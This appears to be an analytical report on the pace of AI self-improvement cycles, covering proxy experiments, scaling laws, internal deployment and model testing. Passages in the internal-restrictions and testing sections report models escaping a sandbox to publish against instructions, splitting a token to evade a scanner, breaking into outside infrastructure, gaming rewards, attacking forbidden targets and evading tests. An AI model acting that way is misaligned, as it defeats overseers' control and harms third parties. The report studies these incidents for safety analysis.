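Supporters of continual learning think that separate training runs could become much less important. Zweiger and colleagues imagine a model that updates its weights during or after a problem, so that it develops with experience. Behrouz and colleagues want to eliminate the division between training and use. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues offer theoretical support for continual learning, arguing that updating weights during use can raise the limit that fixed weights place on what a scaffold can achieve.

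The opposing view is that small updates can't make up for a base model that is too small or poorly designed. A network can store only a limited amount of information. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor agrees that the company uses all of that capacity for one job, software engineering inside Cursor. This makes a smaller, cheaper model competitive at that job, but a model for AI research needs broader abilities.

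The mathematics results from Yuksekgonul and colleagues give some support to both sides. They ran TTT-Discover on an 8-billion-weight Qwen model and on gpt-oss-120b. They also let gpt-oss-120b make the same number of attempts without training. In each problem, the aim was to prove the tightest possible bound on an unknown number.

| Problem | Small model with training | Large model without training | Large model with training |
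|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380932 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50525 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9472 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |

The small model with training beat the large model without it on two of the three problems. A few hundred dollars of training on one problem can therefore sometimes outweigh a large difference in size, although building on earlier solutions also helped. But training improved the large model too, and the trained large model did best on all three problems. So a laboratory that could update its models continually would still have a reason to pretrain better ones.

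Cursor still relied on a larger training effort to produce its next model, Composer 2.5, rather than simply letting live updates accumulate. It introduced the model in May 2026, less than two months after describing the five-hour cycle. The company attributes the model's "substantial improvement" over Composer 2 to more training, harder tasks and new learning methods. Both versions start from Kimi K2.5, a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so this improvement didn't need new pretraining. Cursor is now training another model with SpaceXAI.

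## Small experiments that prepare the full training run

A new base model takes weeks or months to train, but many of the experiments that lead up to it take minutes or hours. In a proxy experiment, a researcher or an AI agent changes the training code, trains a small model with it, and checks whether that model does better than one trained with the old code. Changes that help become candidates for the next full-size run. Agents can repeat this routine around the clock, but the changes don't improve the laboratory's best model until someone does the full-size run.

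### Autoresearch

In *autoresearch* (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives a coding agent a small program for training a language model on a single chip. The agent may edit only one file, which contains the network's design, the optimizer and the training settings. The program trains a model for exactly five minutes and measures how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. The agent keeps the change if the score improves and otherwise restores the old version. The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight.

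Because training time is fixed, a change that slows down each training step has to make up for the lost steps. The agent finds a model that does well after five minutes of training on one kind of chip, and Karpathy warns that results from different machines aren't comparable.

In March 2026, Karpathy let an agent work on a small model for about two days, as Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop*. The agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, or about 3%. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. The small model had 12 layers and the larger one 24, according to *Train your own ChatGPT*, an article by the software vendor Apidog.

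The 11% is a reduction in the time eight H100 chips take to train a model as good as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The record was 2.02 hours in early March, according to the leaderboard of *nanochat*, Karpathy's project for training small chatbots, so an 11% gain saves about 13 minutes. Apidog reports that agent-found changes later cut the time to 1.65 hours.

The test on the larger model is the most convincing part, because some of the best results from 700 short runs will be due to luck. But the larger model is still tiny, taking about $4\times10^{19}$ operations to train, while Grok 3 took roughly eight million times as many. The agent also wasn't improving itself, since the model it tuned was far weaker than the one it ran on. Some critics told Karpathy that companies had long automated such searches under the name AutoML. He replied that the older methods were far weaker because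 they couldn't write arbitrary code or learn from earlier experiments as a language model can.

How much an agent can gain also depends on what it is allowed to change. The largest single improvement on the nanochat leaderboard in early 2026 came from switching to a different training dataset, which cut training time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. The public version of autoresearch keeps the data fixed, so its agent can't make this kind of change.

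### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic gives every new Claude model a similar task. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

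The task measures how well Claude can speed up code when somebody else has set the goal and the test, not whether it can find a training method that produces a better model. The speed-up also depends on how slow the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up.

A rough calculation shows that a laboratory couldn't expect a speedup close to 52 times from improving its own pretraining code. Epoch AI assumes that pretraining already reaches 15 to 35% of a chip's peak speed, so even perfect code could do the same arithmetic only about three to seven times as fast.

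The comparison between models is more informative because they all start from the same code. Opus 4 made the code between two and four times as fast, and Mythos Preview made it more than 32 times as fast. The comparison with people is less complete because Anthropic's figure shows how long a person needs to make the code four times as fast, but not how much faster a person could make it in several weeks.

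### Speed-ups that help a run already under way

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, has sped up the training of a leading model. Gemini models write variations of a program, and automatic tests determine which ones the system builds on. One target was a kernel, a small program that carries out a single operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices by cutting them into blocks called tiles, and the best way to cut them depends on the chip. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve had no description of the hardware and used only measured running times. With AlphaEvolve's rule for choosing tiles, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the rule human experts had designed.

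Google DeepMind (2025) reports that making this kernel 23% faster cut Gemini's training time by 1%. That 1% applies to the whole of training, according to one of the system's researchers in VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*. A 23% higher speed reduces the kernel's running time by about 19%, so a total saving of 1% means that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time. That 5% is the most that any speedup of the kernel could have saved.

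Saving 1% of a 90-day run saves about 22 hours. That is worth a lot of money on tens of thousands of chips, but it hardly changes when the model is ready. AlphaEvolve also shortened the search itself, from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports a similar change at Meta, from weeks to hours, with speed-ups of 1.5 to 2 times on production workloads. Gains may be larger on code that engineers have tuned less. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its models, according to daily.dev's *AlphaEvolve*, a summary of a later DeepMind update.

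Engineers can put a faster kernel into a run that has already started, provided it computes the same result. They stop at a checkpoint, replace the code and continue with the same weights. If 30 days remain, cutting the training time by 1% saves about seven hours. Fixing failures also helps immediately. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the responsible setting in about two hours, which would normally take two to three days.

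Changing the data mix or batch size partway through a training run can also help, but only for the remaining steps. A new network design usually requires a new run.

### How long the other gains wait

Suppose a laboratory starts a full run every $P$ days and each run takes $L$ days. If discoveries arrive evenly, the average time from a discovery to the first finished model that uses it is

$$W = \frac{P}{2} + L.$$

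If a laboratory starts a new 90-day training run every 90 days, an improvement waits an average of 45 days for the next run, so it takes an average of 135 days to reach a finished model. On that schedule, an agent that finds the improvement in an hour instead of a week shortens the whole loop by only about 5%, and by less once tests of the finished model are included. If the laboratory overlaps its runs and starts one every 30 days, the average falls from 135 days to 105. It can't fall below 90 days unless the runs get shorter.

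Faster search still helps because it lets the laboratory collect more improvements before each run starts. If runs were 90 days apart, one agent doing 700 experiments every two days could complete about 31,000 between them. The next model would then improve more, though it wouldn't arrive any sooner.

The small experiments can also use some discoveries straight away. If small models train 11% faster, an agent can run more experiments in a day or train slightly larger models in the same time. This is a feedback loop within the slow one, but the AI model that proposes the experiments stays the same, so its ideas don't get better.

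### Predicting a large run from small ones

Developers can estimate what a change would do at full size with a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to the computation used to train it. A common form is

$$\mathcal{L}(C) = E + aC^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is the computation, $E$ is the error that no amount of training can remove, and $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants. A developer trains several small models of increasing size, fits the curve to their errors, and extends it to the planned run.

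Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compare training methods by their compute-equivalent gain, $f(C)$. If the old method needs computation $C$ to reach some error, the new one needs only $C/f(C)$. Suppose the new method has constants $b$ and $\beta$ in place of $a$ and $\alpha$, and the same $E$. Setting the two errors equal gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}.$$

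If $\alpha=\beta$, the gain is the same at every size, and a small experiment gives the right answer. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the gain grows with computation. The table uses invented values, $\alpha=0.08$ and $\beta=0.10$, for a method that is slightly worse than the old one in small runs.

| Computation (operations) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ | 0.9 |
| $10^{20}$ | 2.3 |
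| $10^{22}$ | 5.7 |
| $10^{26}$ | 36 |

An agent that tested only at $10^{18}$ operations would discard this method. Tests at several sizes would reveal the upward trend, but extrapolating it to larger runs is risky. If the agent estimated the exponent of $C$ from the small runs as 0.25 when it was actually 0.20, its predicted gain at $10^{26}$ operations would be 2.5 times too high.

Gundlach and colleagues found such a trend in the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the most important design change of the past decade. Most language models until 2017 were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time. Today's language models are Transformers, which use attention instead. In experiments with models of up to 29 million weights, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern Transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating the results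 to $1.3\times10^{22}$ operations, the size of a large run in 2023, implies that even an early Transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM.

Later refinements to the Transformer together helped about equally at every model size tested, though most made training less than 2 times as efficient. Small experiments are good at finding changes like these, but the gains don't simply multiply. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing LSTMs, gives an expected 21.7-fold increase in training efficiency for a small model, but the measured increase was 7.9-fold.

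Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the changes they examined produced a total gain of 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023. Two of those changes, the Transformer and a correction to an earlier scaling law, account for 88% of the gain if every doubling counts equally. The benefit of both depends on scale.

### When small results mislead

That earlier law came from Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI in 2020. They trained small models and concluded that developers with more computation should spend most of it on larger models and much less on extra data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the error in the 2020 law to the small size of the models, a failure to count some of their weights, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. Both rules worked about equally well within the range that Kaplan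 and colleagues tested. At the scale of training in 2023, following the old rule would have required 3.7 times as much computation as following the new one, though it is unclear which developers followed it.

The best batch size in a short run can also be wrong for a longer one. In a 10.5-hour autoresearch session that adlrocha describes in *Auto-research*, halving the batch size gave the largest gain. On the nanochat leaderboard, increasing the batch size to one million tokens helped cut the time for a longer run from 2.91 to 2.76 hours. The set-ups differ, so this isn't a strict comparison, but it fits the finding that the critical batch size grows with the amount of training data. In a five-minute run, the extra steps that small batches allow matter more than they do in a longer run.

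A short run on one chip also can't reveal problems that appear only after weeks of training or when thousands of chips exchange data. A discovery may fail to transfer for less obvious reasons too. For example, the Claude agents' method for supervising a stronger model didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

*nanochat* partly guards against such failures. A developer sets only the number of layers, and the program calculates the other settings from that number. Karpathy accepts only changes that work at every depth.

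Small experiments have produced ideas that work in much larger models. METR (2026) studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model with 124 million weights to a fixed error as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The third record introduced the Muon optimizer, which the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used to train their far larger models.

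Few of the contest's gains were discoveries of this kind. Ideas taken directly from papers and software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas by a further factor of 3, and new inventions by a further factor of 1.6. The records also leave out failed attempts. AI agents share credit with people for four records, and METR judged all four of the agents' contributions fairly simple, though not clearly different from recent human ones. One of the agents noticed that the program had been ignoring a setting for months. According to a self-reported claim in a June 2026 post, *Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system* (CLS, 2026), an automated system at the company Recursive had achieved the best results on both speedruns.

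Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress in between is incremental work, which Claude already does well. Gundlach and colleagues argue instead that the rare changes produced most of the efficiency gains, and that small experiments would have greatly underestimated them. Their account depends on extending results from small models by several orders of magnitude, though the two changes still account for most of the gain when the estimated difference in exponents is 25% larger or smaller. But the experiments didn't cover reinforcement learning or better data, which brought nanochat its largest gain, so incremental work may matter more than the 88% suggests.

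### How many ideas need a large test

Karpathy expects labs to let many agents tune small models and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". Each promotion makes the test more reliable but also slower and more expensive. If a full run takes 90 days, and the lab spends the same total computation on tests that each use a tenth of the chips, the tests would take 900 days one at a time, or 90 days if ten ran at once.

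| Size of each test, as a share of the full run | Tests the laboratory can afford | Time per test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 | About 2 hours |
| 1% | 100 | 9 days |
| 10% | 10 | 90 days |

If two-hour tests can identify nearly all useful changes, agents can do most of the preparation quickly. But if many of them need a test at 10% of the full run's size, the research before a run could take as long as the run itself.

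Gundlach and colleagues don't estimate what share of discoveries needs a test close to full size, and the contest METR studied involved only small models. The 88% measures how much efficiency the changes added, not how many discoveries needed large tests. Laboratories could help estimate the share from their own records. Cunningham and colleagues say one of the biggest unknowns is how research spending is divided among staff, data, experiments and running AI models.

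A laboratory can run fewer large tests by trying many changes together, as Karpathy did with his 20. But if the combined test goes badly, the laboratory needs more tests to find out which change caused the problem.

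## Using unreleased models inside the laboratory

The cycle ends when the laboratory's own staff or agents start using the new model in their research. The public release usually comes weeks or months later, so a cycle time measured to the release date is too long. A company may also never release a model that it uses every day.

### From early checkpoint to release

The dates for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview are unusually well documented. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) collects them from the company's own publications. Anthropic's staff poll provides another date.

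| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| Before February 24, 2026 | Training produces a series of checkpoints |
| February 24 | An early version becomes available inside Anthropic |
| March | Anthropic polls 130 members of its research teams about working with the model |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces the model and opens it to a small group of cybersecurity partners |
| General release | None planned as of April, because of the model's hacking abilities |

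Internal use began 42 days before the announcement. In the earlier example, where a new 90-day run started every 90 days, an improvement took an average of 135 days to reach a finished model. Adding the 42 days until an announcement would give 177 days, which overstates the time by about 31%. Counting until general release would give no figure for this model.

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* The version staff used may have been weaker than the one Anthropic announced. The dates also don't show when work on the model began, only when the cycle ended.

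In the March poll, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI model. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Anyone who already worked productively with an older Claude model must have gained even less by switching to Mythos Preview.

### Early versions that help with their own training

A model can help with its own development. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 5, 2026) that the team behind this programming model used early versions to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. This is possible because a checkpoint is already a working model, even if further training will change its weights.

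OpenAI gives several examples of how its staff used Codex, its programming agent, for the release. Researchers used it to monitor the training run and to build applications that showed how the new model's behaviour differed from that of earlier ones. Engineers used it to adapt the scaffold to the new model. A data scientist used it to analyse the results of early user tests, and it summarised thousands of data points in under three minutes.

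These uses can reduce the time a training run loses to failures and the time people spend on testing and preparing the release, but they don't remove the run's serial steps. OpenAI calls the acceleration powerful, but it doesn't report how much time the team saved or when the team began using the early versions. Some of the examples mention only Codex, so an older model may have done part of the work.

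### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's AI research and development work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* give the definitions and results.

| Level | What it means | Share of the work in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | From no AI involvement to less than AL3 | Under 10% |
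| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | At least 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI finds the problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution without people | None |

In February, Claude led less than 1% of the work. Anthropic produced these figures itself, from Slack messages and other internal records, and notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. A task can move from AL3 to AL4 and still take just as long if most of that time is spent waiting for a training run.

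Outsiders may eventually be able to check such figures. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to its employees'.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. A system could meet that definition while doing only a small share of the laboratory's work, so the claim isn't comparable with Anthropic's 26%.

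This claim also relies on the company's own measurements. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked about 25 hours, or 3.1 eight-hour days, for every day of human work. The organisation's output had not necessarily quadrupled, because an hour of agent work may achieve much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's work. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

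Anthropic has tested this kind of judgement. It picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude was about to take an unproductive detour, and asked several Claude models to suggest the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, scored 51%. But in a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Mythos Preview may therefore be useful as a second opinion when a project is going badly, but the results don't justify letting it choose the direction alone.

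### How far internal use runs ahead of release

Developers rarely publish the date when staff first get a model, so most estimates of the lead rely on related dates. Delaney and colleagues compiled several such dates from the developers' documentation. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI* adds two older cases at OpenAI. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) suspects that OpenAI's staff gained access to GPT-6 Astra in late July, based on a chart that shows its researchers' spending on agents rising sharply at that time.

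| Model | What the figure covers | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Internal use and safety testing before release | About 6 months |
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining to release | About 7 months |
| o1 | Time OpenAI kept the model secret | 10 months |
| GPT-5 | METR's access before release | 3 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal availability to announcement | 6 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Willison's guess at first staff access to release | 5 to 6 weeks |

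The figure for GPT-5 is a lower limit, because staff may have had the model before METR did. The estimate for Astra is also uncertain. Spending on agents remained high after OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments on August 7, so other models or new working habits may explain some of the increase in spending. The recent evidence suggests a lead of about six weeks, but that is based on one documented case and one guess.

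Anthropic and OpenAI also appear to have used Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 internally before release, according to an updated version of *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Company staff therefore probably normally use a model before its release, even when outsiders don't know for how long.

Competition gives companies a reason to keep the gap between their internal and public models short. Redwood Research thinks companies now tend to release models fairly quickly after training and testing, mainly because rivals are close behind. Researchers interviewed in 2025 for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* mostly believed that the best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones. Investors are also more likely to fund a company they believe has the best model, and it is hard to convince them of that while the model is secret.

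That incentive could weaken as models become better at AI research, because releasing them would also help competitors. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers what they expected companies to do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep the models internal and 20% expected a public release. One participant expected companies to keep a large base model for themselves and sell cheaper models distilled from it. Outsiders could then learn very little from release dates about the model doing the research.

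Even after a release, the internal version may be more useful than the public one, because developers can give staff versions without the usual safety filters. In June 2026, Anthropic announced hidden safeguards that would make Claude Fable 5 less helpful to outsiders building frontier models. It withdrew the policy after researchers objected, as Willison reports.

### What slows adoption

The benefit of access to a new model grows as more of the laboratory's staff use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that use rises steadily from zero to all staff over eight weeks. During that time, the laboratory gets half the help that full use would have provided, as if everyone had started four weeks late. Slow adoption can therefore cancel much of a six-week lead.

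Running agents takes chips that the laboratory could otherwise use for experiments, training or customers. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at the prices customers pay, which would come to more than $150,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day, which would come to more than $1.75 million. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower.

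Staff also have to change how they work. The median OpenAI researcher spent almost nothing on agents in February, when GPT-5.3-Codex came out, and about $150 a day in June. Better models account for some of the later growth, so these figures don't isolate the effect of habit. In another sign of changing habits, attendance fell at one OpenAI team's regular sessions to help researchers fix their experiments, so the team stopped holding them.

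Once agents write most of the code, people may not be able to check it fast enough. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human review had become a bottleneck. The company acknowledges that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Claude now also reviews every proposed change. In a retrospective test, Claude's review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chatbot site.

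Automatic monitoring of agents causes much less delay. About 30,000 agents run at a time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and a monitor checks each action before it happens, usually within seconds. In August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 out of a billion. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and people receive only around 50 of them.

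### When a laboratory restricts its own models

A serious failure can delay internal use far more than monitoring does. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had paused internal deployment of a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, about two months earlier.

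During one internal test, the model worked on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun where the aim is to train a small model in as few steps as possible. It found a better way to lower the learning rate at the end of training. It had instructions to post the results only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but the contest's instructions called for a public submission. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then published the result.

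In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using a login token to reach other systems' private solutions. The model split the token into pieces and reassembled it later to keep the scanner from recognising it. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this kind of behaviour. The company built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions. It then restored limited access, several weeks before the July 20 post. OpenAI doesn't report how long the pause lasted.

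The speedrun incident also shows that an unreleased model can speed up research elsewhere. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other contestants had already seen the method. While the model was still internal, a series of record entries that cut the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890 all cited the method, and Claude Opus 4.7 used it in an entry too.

OpenAI added more restrictions after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. On August 7, early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities led to the move to more secure environments. Many workloads then stayed paused until staff upgraded their environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber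 risks*.

In the week after August 7, the chips allocated to reinforcement-learning work on Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%. Chips allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in this group of workloads, and that total use fell by about 2%. Restricting the newest model therefore delayed work on it, while most of the computation this freed moved to other models.

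Such restrictions may shorten the time staff can use a model before its release. Companies could once give a model to staff with fewer checks than a release to customers would require. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI now acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities. If a laboratory must finish more of its tests before staff can use a model, the cycle ends later even if the release date stays the same.

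### Rules on internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers the internal use of frontier models. Developers must describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also review their safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company, and submit summaries of their risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has largely identical requirements.

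Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage risks from the models' development and use, but it doesn't specify whether purely internal use counts. Companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice must also tell the European AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop other models.

None of these rules requires a regulator's approval before staff can start using a new model. Delaney and colleagues note that the two state laws set no minimum standard for a developer's safety plan, though the developer has to follow the plan it publishes. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that the laws do not clearly separate exempt research from regulated deployment, so a laboratory might avoid the duties by treating everyday use as research. For now, the rules probably add more reporting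 work than delay.

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard has suggested a much stricter limit, in a thread that Willison quotes. The laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. Howard opposes slowing AI progress, but says a laboratory that claims to want a slowdown should do this. He argues that, by definition, the frontier would then stop advancing. That seems too strong, because the leading laboratory could continue its research with older models and human researchers, and its competitors could use the best model to overtake it.

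## Testing a model before it is used

Developers mostly decide how long to test a new model before staff or customers can use it, because there are few legal requirements. Many tests come after the training run, so they lengthen the cycle unless developers can start them earlier.

### The main kinds of test

Capability benchmarks measure how well a model does on fixed sets of tasks, such as programming or mathematics problems. A program usually scores the answers. As with tests of a new scaffold, a benchmark whose tasks run in parallel takes little longer than its longest task.

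Dangerous-capability tests check whether the model could help cause severe harm, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They often need specialists. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), experts tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. It could, and OpenAI rated its cybersecurity capability as Critical, the higher of the two risk levels in the company's safety framework.

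Alignment tests check whether a model keeps to its instructions and limits. In one, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and left forbidden targets within reach. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went for those targets in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra went for them in none.

Outside evaluators can reach a different verdict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results can be correct because the two tests put the models in different situations, but anyone who relied on only one would have misjudged Astra.

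When a test reveals a problem, the developer changes the training or adds a safeguard, then tests again. It also repeats old tests to check that earlier problems haven't returned. For Astra, OpenAI repeated tests with known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and then had automated attackers look for new ones.

### What can start before training ends

A developer can test checkpoints while training continues, which can save a lot of time. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards. For example, it wrote notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic returned to an earlier checkpoint and lost only three days of training. Anthropic hadn't detected a tendency to game rewards in an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, until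 late in training.

Developers can also write new tests and build test environments while the model trains, but some preparation requires the model itself. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to first have the model try, under close supervision, to escape from the sandbox. The organisations should also confirm that each exercise is solvable, because agents given an impossible task often look for a way around it.

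The last safety tests have to wait for the finished model, since reinforcement learning can change its behaviour until the final step. A fix then changes the model again. Suppose one round of tests takes $d$ days, a fix takes $f$ days, and each version passes with probability $p$. The laboratory needs $1/p$ rounds on average, so the average total is

$$D = \frac{d}{p} + \left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)f.$$

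Suppose a round of testing takes ten days, fixing the model after a failed round takes seven, and the model has a 25% chance of passing each round. Testing and fixing then take 61 days on average. Making the tests twice as fast reduces this to 41 days. If tests during training catch enough problems to raise the chance of passing to 50%, the total falls to 27 days, even with ten-day rounds.

### How long testing has taken

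The time between first internal use and release, a rough upper limit on testing time, was about six months for GPT-4 and six weeks for Claude Mythos Preview. Testers can get much less time. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, though METR had three weeks with GPT-5 that summer.

OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days after warning that the model might reach the Critical level. The company spent part of that time strengthening safeguards, and some of the testing must have come before August 7. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* guesses that Claude Fable 5.1 also finished training well before its release and spent the last few weeks in safety clearance.

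These figures cover different activities, so they don't give a reliable trend. The tests a model must pass before staff can use it matter most for self-improvement, but developers rarely publish how long those tests take.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models with High capability, and also during development for models that reach Critical capability. Astra is the first model to reach Critical, so it needs safeguards during development too.

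### Why testing could take longer

As agents become able to work for longer, testing them requires longer tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. For an early version of Mythos Preview, it could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. A test set with too few longer tasks can't distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 100-hour one.

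Comparing a model with people also takes longer when the tasks are longer. If three people each attempt 50 tasks that take 40 hours apiece, the work takes 6,000 hours, or about three years for one person. A group of 150 qualified people could finish in a week, but a laboratory may not find that many specialists. It can at least collect the human results while the model is still training. The model's attempts have to come later, and they also take more time on longer tasks.

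Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once scores reach the maximum. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also worried that test material in the training data (contamination) had made the score misleading, so it built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. If a model attempts 20 tasks once each and solves half, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so a set that small reveals only large differences.

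Safety tests have the further difficulty that a serious failure may be rare. If it happens with probability $q$ in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in a fraction $q$ of runs, a tester needs about $3/q$ runs. A failure that happens once in 100 runs takes about 300 runs to find, and one that happens once in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Astra's clean record in OpenAI's test therefore makes frequent failures of that kind unlikely, but the test could easily have missed rare ones. Longer tasks make each run more expensive. They also give a persistent model more opportunities to do something unwanted, as OpenAI found with the model whose internal use it paused.

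Models may also recognise a test and behave better than they would in actual use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants better testing partly because powerful models may evade assessments, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*. More realistic tests would help, but they take more work to build and are harder to contain. It can also be dangerous for a model to mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic suspects that its models did this in incidents it disclosed in July, continuing to treat their surroundings as a simulation after seeing evidence that they had reached the real internet.

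### How far automated testing has gone

AI systems already do a lot of this work. OpenAI has an automated system, GPT-Red, for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. During a pause in training in September, the company also had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training.

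People still have to decide what to do about many of the problems that automated tests find. Anthropic automatically reviews its reinforcement-learning environments before and during training, but a person had to judge each one the system flagged. By spring 2026, the company was creating environments faster than it could check them. In April, it stopped all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt the review process and flagged more than 10% of the environments for repair. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

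Automated monitoring during training also uses chips. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors, though the figure varies a lot. If a laboratory has no spare chips, generating rollouts would take about 20% longer, so a 30-day reinforcement-learning run that spends 25 days generating rollouts would take 35 days. This overhead recurs in every monitored run, whereas a pause delays training once.

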